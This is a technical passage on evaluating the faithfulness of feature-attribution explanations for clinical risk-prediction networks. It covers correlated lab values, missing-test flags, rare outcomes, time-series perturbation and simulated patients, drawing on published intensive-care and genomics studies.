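Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood, so both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, and a network computes the score 2·creatinine + 2·urea from their standardized values. A patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a score of 8.

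Replacing this patient's creatinine with the average, 0, lowers the score by 4, as the coefficient predicts. But among people with such a high urea, the expected creatinine is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about 1 in 55,000 of these people has a creatinine of 0 or below. A deep network has had almost no training on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

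A more realistic replacement is 1.8, the value expected from the urea result, which lowers the score by only 0.4. Replacing urea in the same way also lowers it by 0.4. Each measurement therefore seems almost irrelevant on its own, but replacing both with their averages lowers the score by 8, which is the whole score.

Realistic replacement also makes different networks look alike. A second network that computes 4·urea and ignores creatinine gives this patient the same score, and across all patients the two networks' scores have a correlation of about 0.97. Realistic replacements of creatinine and urea lower the first network's score by 0.4 each, and the second's by 0 and 0.8. Replacement with averages separates the networks clearly (4 each, compared with 0 and 8), but it creates a combination of values that almost no patient has. The test with frozen coefficients also has trouble telling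 networks apart. Both measurements usually change together in realistic neighbours, so the coefficients (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 4) predict nearly the same change.

The best remedy is to remove correlated measurements as a group and compare the resulting drop with the sum of their contributions. For the kidney measurements, both numbers are 8. This shows that the network relies on kidney function, but not how it divides the weight between the two measurements, because a display that attributed the entire 8 to creatinine would also pass.

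Researchers also have to choose how to group the variables. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 intensive-care variables into ten clinical groups, such as kidney and liver. They put 24 of the variables in two groups each. Blood gases, for example, are in two because they reflect both breathing and metabolism.

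When information is spread over many inputs, removing even the top-ranked ones may have little effect. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested explanations of networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Two of the proteins favour stretches rich in particular DNA letters. For these two, masking positions in order of importance barely changed one network's output, whichever of five explanation methods was used to rank them. Zhou and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably found the features behind the predictions. Another possible reason is that no position was decisive, because every part of the sequence had the same excess of those letters.

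### Missing tests and zero contributions

Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the absence of a test is informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with three-year survival, regardless of its result. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did for 118 of them.

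A network can use the fact that a test is missing without showing this in the explanation. Some networks, such as Kadra and colleagues', fill gaps with the average, which is zero after standardization, so a missing test always contributes 0. Many developers also give the network a flag for each test, which is 1 if somebody ordered it. Even without flags, a network may recognize a gap because few real results exactly equal the average.

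Take lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect shock. Suppose the flag goes only to the coefficient generator, which outputs an intercept of −1 if the patient has a lactate result and −3 if not. The coefficient of lactate is 1. The table shows three patients who are otherwise identical:

| Lactate | Displayed contribution | Intercept | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
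| Not ordered | 0 | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| Ordered, average result | 0 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Ordered, 1.5 above average | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% |

The first two patients have the same lactate contribution, although a lactate order raises the odds by a factor of 7.4. This makes removal tests ambiguous. For the third patient, setting the value to 0 and leaving the flag at 1 lowers the score by 1.5, as the explanation predicts. Setting the flag to 0 as well lowers the score by 3.5, so the explanation appears to be wrong by 2 points. An experimenter who reports only that "lactate was removed" could have obtained either result. For the first patient, replacing the missing value with the average changes nothing, so the test cannot detect that the missing value matters.

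Yeo and colleagues faced the same choice when they adapted gradient-based explanations to hospital records. They note that comparing a measurement with an empty input credits the fact that it was taken, whereas comparing it with the variable's median credits its value. They chose the median because it gave better results on removal tests, but a median baseline does not show how much it mattered that the measurement was taken.

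A developer can address this by giving the flags their own coefficients in the linear readout. In the example, the lactate order would then contribute 2 points and the result 1.5, and an experimenter could test each separately. *From principles to practice*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, similarly recommends making missing data visible instead of hiding it behind outputs that look precise. But flags double the number of features and are correlated with each other. For example, laboratories often measure creatinine and urea in the same panel, so their flags are nearly identical.

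Testing explanations only on patients with complete records avoids missing data, but it can select for sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). An explanation that passes a test on complete records may therefore be reliable mainly for the very sick.

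A network may also assign weight to a test that nobody performed. Yeo and colleagues found a pattern in one network's internal activity that represented stable circulation. One of its three main variables was NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure, but none of the patients they examined for this pattern had an NT-proBNP result. The network may have inferred something about the heart from other measurements, or the weight may mean nothing. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from the clinical record.

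### Many features and few patients

A record with 1,000 features has 499,500 feature pairs. If one run of the network takes a millisecond, removing every single feature takes one second per patient, and removing every pair takes more than eight minutes. For 10,000 patients, removing every pair would take 58 days. Testing a random sample of pairs is faster but can miss rare interactions. If only 50 of the pairs interact, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

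Having many features also leaves each patient without close neighbours. With two independent, standardized features and 10,000 patients, a typical patient's nearest neighbour is about 0.02 units away. With 1,000 such features, the nearest neighbour is about 41 units away, only slightly closer than the average patient at 45. Real features are correlated, so the effect is usually weaker, but a "nearby" patient may still differ in dozens of ways.

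The distance between patients mainly weakens the tests of local fidelity and stability. An artificial neighbour a quarter of the way to the nearest patient would still be 10 units away, and the coefficients may legitimately differ at that distance. Small artificial steps avoid this problem, but each step tests only one direction, which was already a limitation for the widest OpenML tables.

A coefficient may be estimated from very few patients. If 0.5% of 10,000 patients received a certain drug and 10% of those died, the network has only five deaths from which to learn the drug's coefficient. If that coefficient also varies with age and kidney function, there may be no deaths among patients who received the drug and are similar to the one whose prediction is being explained. The network still outputs a precise coefficient. Removing the drug from the input may confirm that the network uses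 this coefficient, but it doesn't test whether the data support it.

An average over all patients can hide such cases. MIT's *In bias we trust?* describes a study in which simple models that approximate a black box were up to 21% less faithful for disadvantaged groups. A coefficient generator could have similar gaps. The practical remedy is to test only the features that the display shows a doctor, plus some random ones as a control, and to report the errors by patient group with the number of patients in each.

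### Rare outcomes

Many removal scores measure the change in probability, which is small when the probability is already close to zero. In the next table, removing a feature lowers the logit by 1 for each of four patients:

| Probability before | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −1.00 | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −3.20 | 3.9% | 6.1 |
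| 1% | −4.60 | −5.60 | 0.37% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −7.91 | 0.037% | 0.063 |

The feature has the same effect on the odds for every patient, but the drop in probability is over 300 times as large for the first patient as for the last. A few high-risk patients can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the average drop. If 990 patients have a risk of 1% and ten have a risk of 50%, the ten are 1% of the patients but account for 27% of the average drop.

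When an outcome is rare and hard to predict, a good ranking of features and a random one both produce drops in predicted probability close to zero for most patients. This affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves whenever researchers calculate them from probabilities, as Fan and colleagues did. Their networks predicted diabetic ketoacidosis, a rare outcome, with an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.08 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect.

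Measuring the drop in logits removes this distortion but can exaggerate trivial changes. A fall in risk from 0.1% to 0.01% is a drop of 2.3 logits, but it would rarely affect a doctor's decision. Reporting the drop in both logits and probability, with separate results for high-risk patients, is the best compromise.

Using logits does not help with tests that rely on actual outcomes, such as predicting death from the coefficients alone. Suppose 20 of 2,000 test patients died and this test gives an AUROC of 0.80. The standard error is about 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be 0.70 or 0.90. If the full network's AUROC is 0.85, the developer cannot tell whether the coefficients predict death nearly as well as the network or much worse. Narrowing the range requires test data with more deaths, which the developer could get by combining records from several hospitals.

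### Measurements over time

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 130 beats per minute at one, two and three o'clock. Replacing the middle value with the average, 85, creates a sudden drop and recovery that never happened. A network that responds to rapid changes may then change its output even if it hardly uses the level of the heart rate. Replacing the middle value with a neighbouring one gives 130, so the output stays the same even if the network relies heavily on heart rate.

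*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) varies whole stretches of a series instead of isolated points when calculating an explanation. The same idea helps with removal tests. An experimenter can replace six hours of heart rates with plausible, calmer readings and compare the result with the sum of the six contributions. As with correlated measurements, this loses detail, because it no longer shows which hour mattered.

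Jang and colleagues also found that removing many points together can hide their effects. If low blood pressure raises a score by 2 and a normal temperature lowers it by 2, removing both changes nothing. They propose removing points one at a time, in order of importance, and adding up the sizes of the changes:

CPD = Σ_k ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

Here F is the list of class probabilities, x_k is the record without its k most important points, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference.

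One test used a network that predicts death in intensive care. Masking the 10% of points with the largest absolute integrated gradients left 97.4% of predictions in the same class. Ranking the points by signed value instead, so that the top points all pushed in the same direction, left only 85.5% in the same class, which made the signed ranking appear better. On CPD, the absolute ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed one.

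These effects are small. The CPD values cover 50 removals and include the changes in the probabilities of both death and survival, so a total of 0.342 means a removal changed the risk of death by about a third of a percentage point on average.

Cancellation is less of a problem for generated coefficients. Their contributions have signs, so the predicted change in the score from removing the blood pressure and the temperature together is 0, which the experimenter can check. CPD also has a separate weakness, because it adds up any erratic responses to the partly altered records.

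### Effect sizes in intensive-care models

Yeo and colleagues ran one of the most detailed sets of removal tests on clinical time series. They trained five kinds of network to predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in two public databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Their post-hoc explanation method, TI-SAE, breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, each with its own variables and time window, and selects the patterns that matter most for each prediction.

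The main test replaced up to half of a patient's measurements, starting with the most important, with the same patient's value of that variable at the nearest other time. The score, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), is roughly the average change in the prediction. The table shows results on MIMIC-III for one network, a transformer that sorts values into bins.

| Ranking | Death | Stay longer than seven days |
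|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.149 | 0.041 |
| Attention weights | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Dynamask | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.002 |

When the outcome was death, the best ranking changed the prediction by about 0.15 and the random one by 0.001, a difference much too large to be chance. For long stays, no method changed the prediction by more than 0.051. Averaged over all three outcomes and both databases, TI-SAE scored 0.086 on this network and the random ranking scored 0.002. Without the random ranking for comparison, a reader could easily dismiss a value such as 0.04 as noise.

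These records are also so redundant that replacing a random half of the measurements with neighbouring values changed the predicted risk of death by only 0.005 on average. That average includes both increases and decreases, which may have cancelled out, so individual predictions could have moved more.

Even the larger effects may overstate the change in actual risk. About 14% of the patients died, and Yeo and colleagues weighted the training cases so that deaths and survivals counted equally overall. This weighting multiplies the predicted odds of death by about six, so an otherwise accurate network would output 24% for a patient whose real risk is 5%. A drop of 0.149 in that output, to about 9%, corresponds to a drop in real risk from 5% to 1.7%.

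The choice of replacement affected both the size of the effects and the order of the methods. These are the averages for the same network over all outcomes and both databases:

| Ranking | Measurement deleted | Replaced with the median | Replaced with a neighbouring value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
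| Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

TI-SAE was best in the first and third columns, and integrated gradients in the second. On another network, STraTS, Dynamask had by far the highest score when measurements were deleted (0.252), but less than half the best score when they were replaced with neighbouring values (0.034, compared with 0.071). The larger effects in the first column may arise partly because deleting a measurement also removes the information that someone took it, and partly because the shortened records are unfamiliar to the network.

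Integrated gradients lost its lead over random selection on sufficiency, where lower is better. When Yeo and colleagues kept only the top 10% of measurements, the predicted risk of death in MIMIC-III changed by 0.164 with integrated gradients and by 0.056 with a random selection. TI-SAE again did well, with a change of −0.004.

### Agreement with medical knowledge

Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense may not be a reliable substitute for these difficult tests. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients. According to the summary of this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can help people study a model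 in general, but users often cannot tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible and fall back on intuition.

People tend to trust the explanation intuitively. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a system that warns of sepsis and names low blood pressure as the main factor. A doctor will naturally infer that sepsis caused the pressure to drop. This inference is medically plausible, but it comes from the doctor and would be just as plausible if the network had relied on something else. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes this as confirmation bias and warns that people interpret explanations favourably even when the AI is inaccurate.

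A visible formula may not help either. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment, cited by Ghassemi, in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when it showed how it weighted its inputs than when it was a black box. She thinks doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population.

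Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mainly to images. If an explanation highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether the network detected a kidney or something else there. Each feature in a health record, however, has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. The doctor may distrust the network if it treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Many such reports could also reveal a general fault in the model.

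This reply is a convincing case for displaying explanations, because doctors do recognize suspicious variables, but it doesn't show that the displayed numbers are faithful. A doctor can see from the label "glucose" which measurement a coefficient multiplies, but not whether the coefficient describes the effect of glucose on the score. The doctor also can't see that an unordered test affected the intercept.

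Judging explanations by medical knowledge can also penalize a faithful one. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A doctor would rightly object to the negative weight on asthma, but the explanation described the model correctly, which is how the researchers discovered the danger. A developer who preferred plausible explanations might have chosen a network that hid the same pattern.

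Yeo and colleagues measured both properties. They counted an explanation as plausible if it highlighted values that indicate severe organ failure. On the STraTS network, the most plausible method, WinIT, had a removal score of 0.032, less than half the best score. In a separate comparison of written explanations, a language model and four doctors preferred the reasoning based on TI-SAE's patterns. But when Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison without the patterns' medical labels, the clear advantage disappeared.

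Researchers nevertheless often judge explanations by whether they look plausible. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on explanations in genomics. They found that 86% of the studies used a single explanation method and nearly half relied on visual inspection. Most reported only one to three successful examples. Zhou and colleagues could find convincing examples even on tasks where the explanations usually missed the true binding site.

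### Simulated patients

Simulating patients removes some of these problems. Researchers can choose the correlation between creatinine and urea, the reasons for ordering each test, and a rule for the risk of death. They then know exactly what should replace a missing value, as with the artificial data of XAI-Bench. They can also calculate each patient's true risk, so they do not have to wait for enough deaths.

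The main limit, which critics also raised against XAI-Bench, is that a network may not learn the rule. If the rule is 2·creatinine + 2·urea, a network may learn something close to 4·urea and still predict well. Researchers therefore have to compare the coefficients with both the rule and the network's own responses.

Simulation is more useful for checking whether the tests work. Researchers can build a network by hand with a known fault, such as the one that displays (7, 0) but responds like (1, 3), and see whether a test detects it. They can then raise the correlation from 0 to 0.9, delete more of the measurements or lower the death rate from 50% to 1% to find where the test fails. If a test misses a planted fault under conditions like those in a hospital's data, a good result on that hospital's real network is weak evidence that the network's explanations are faithful.

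Simulated records are simpler than real ones because nobody fully knows why doctors order tests or how a patient's measurements influence one another. A compromise is to keep real patients' measurements, with their gaps and correlations, and simulate only the outcome. This preserves most of the difficulties in the inputs but cannot reproduce the influence of things the record leaves out. For example, a nurse's impression that a patient looks worse may affect both the tests doctors order and the patient's chance of survival.
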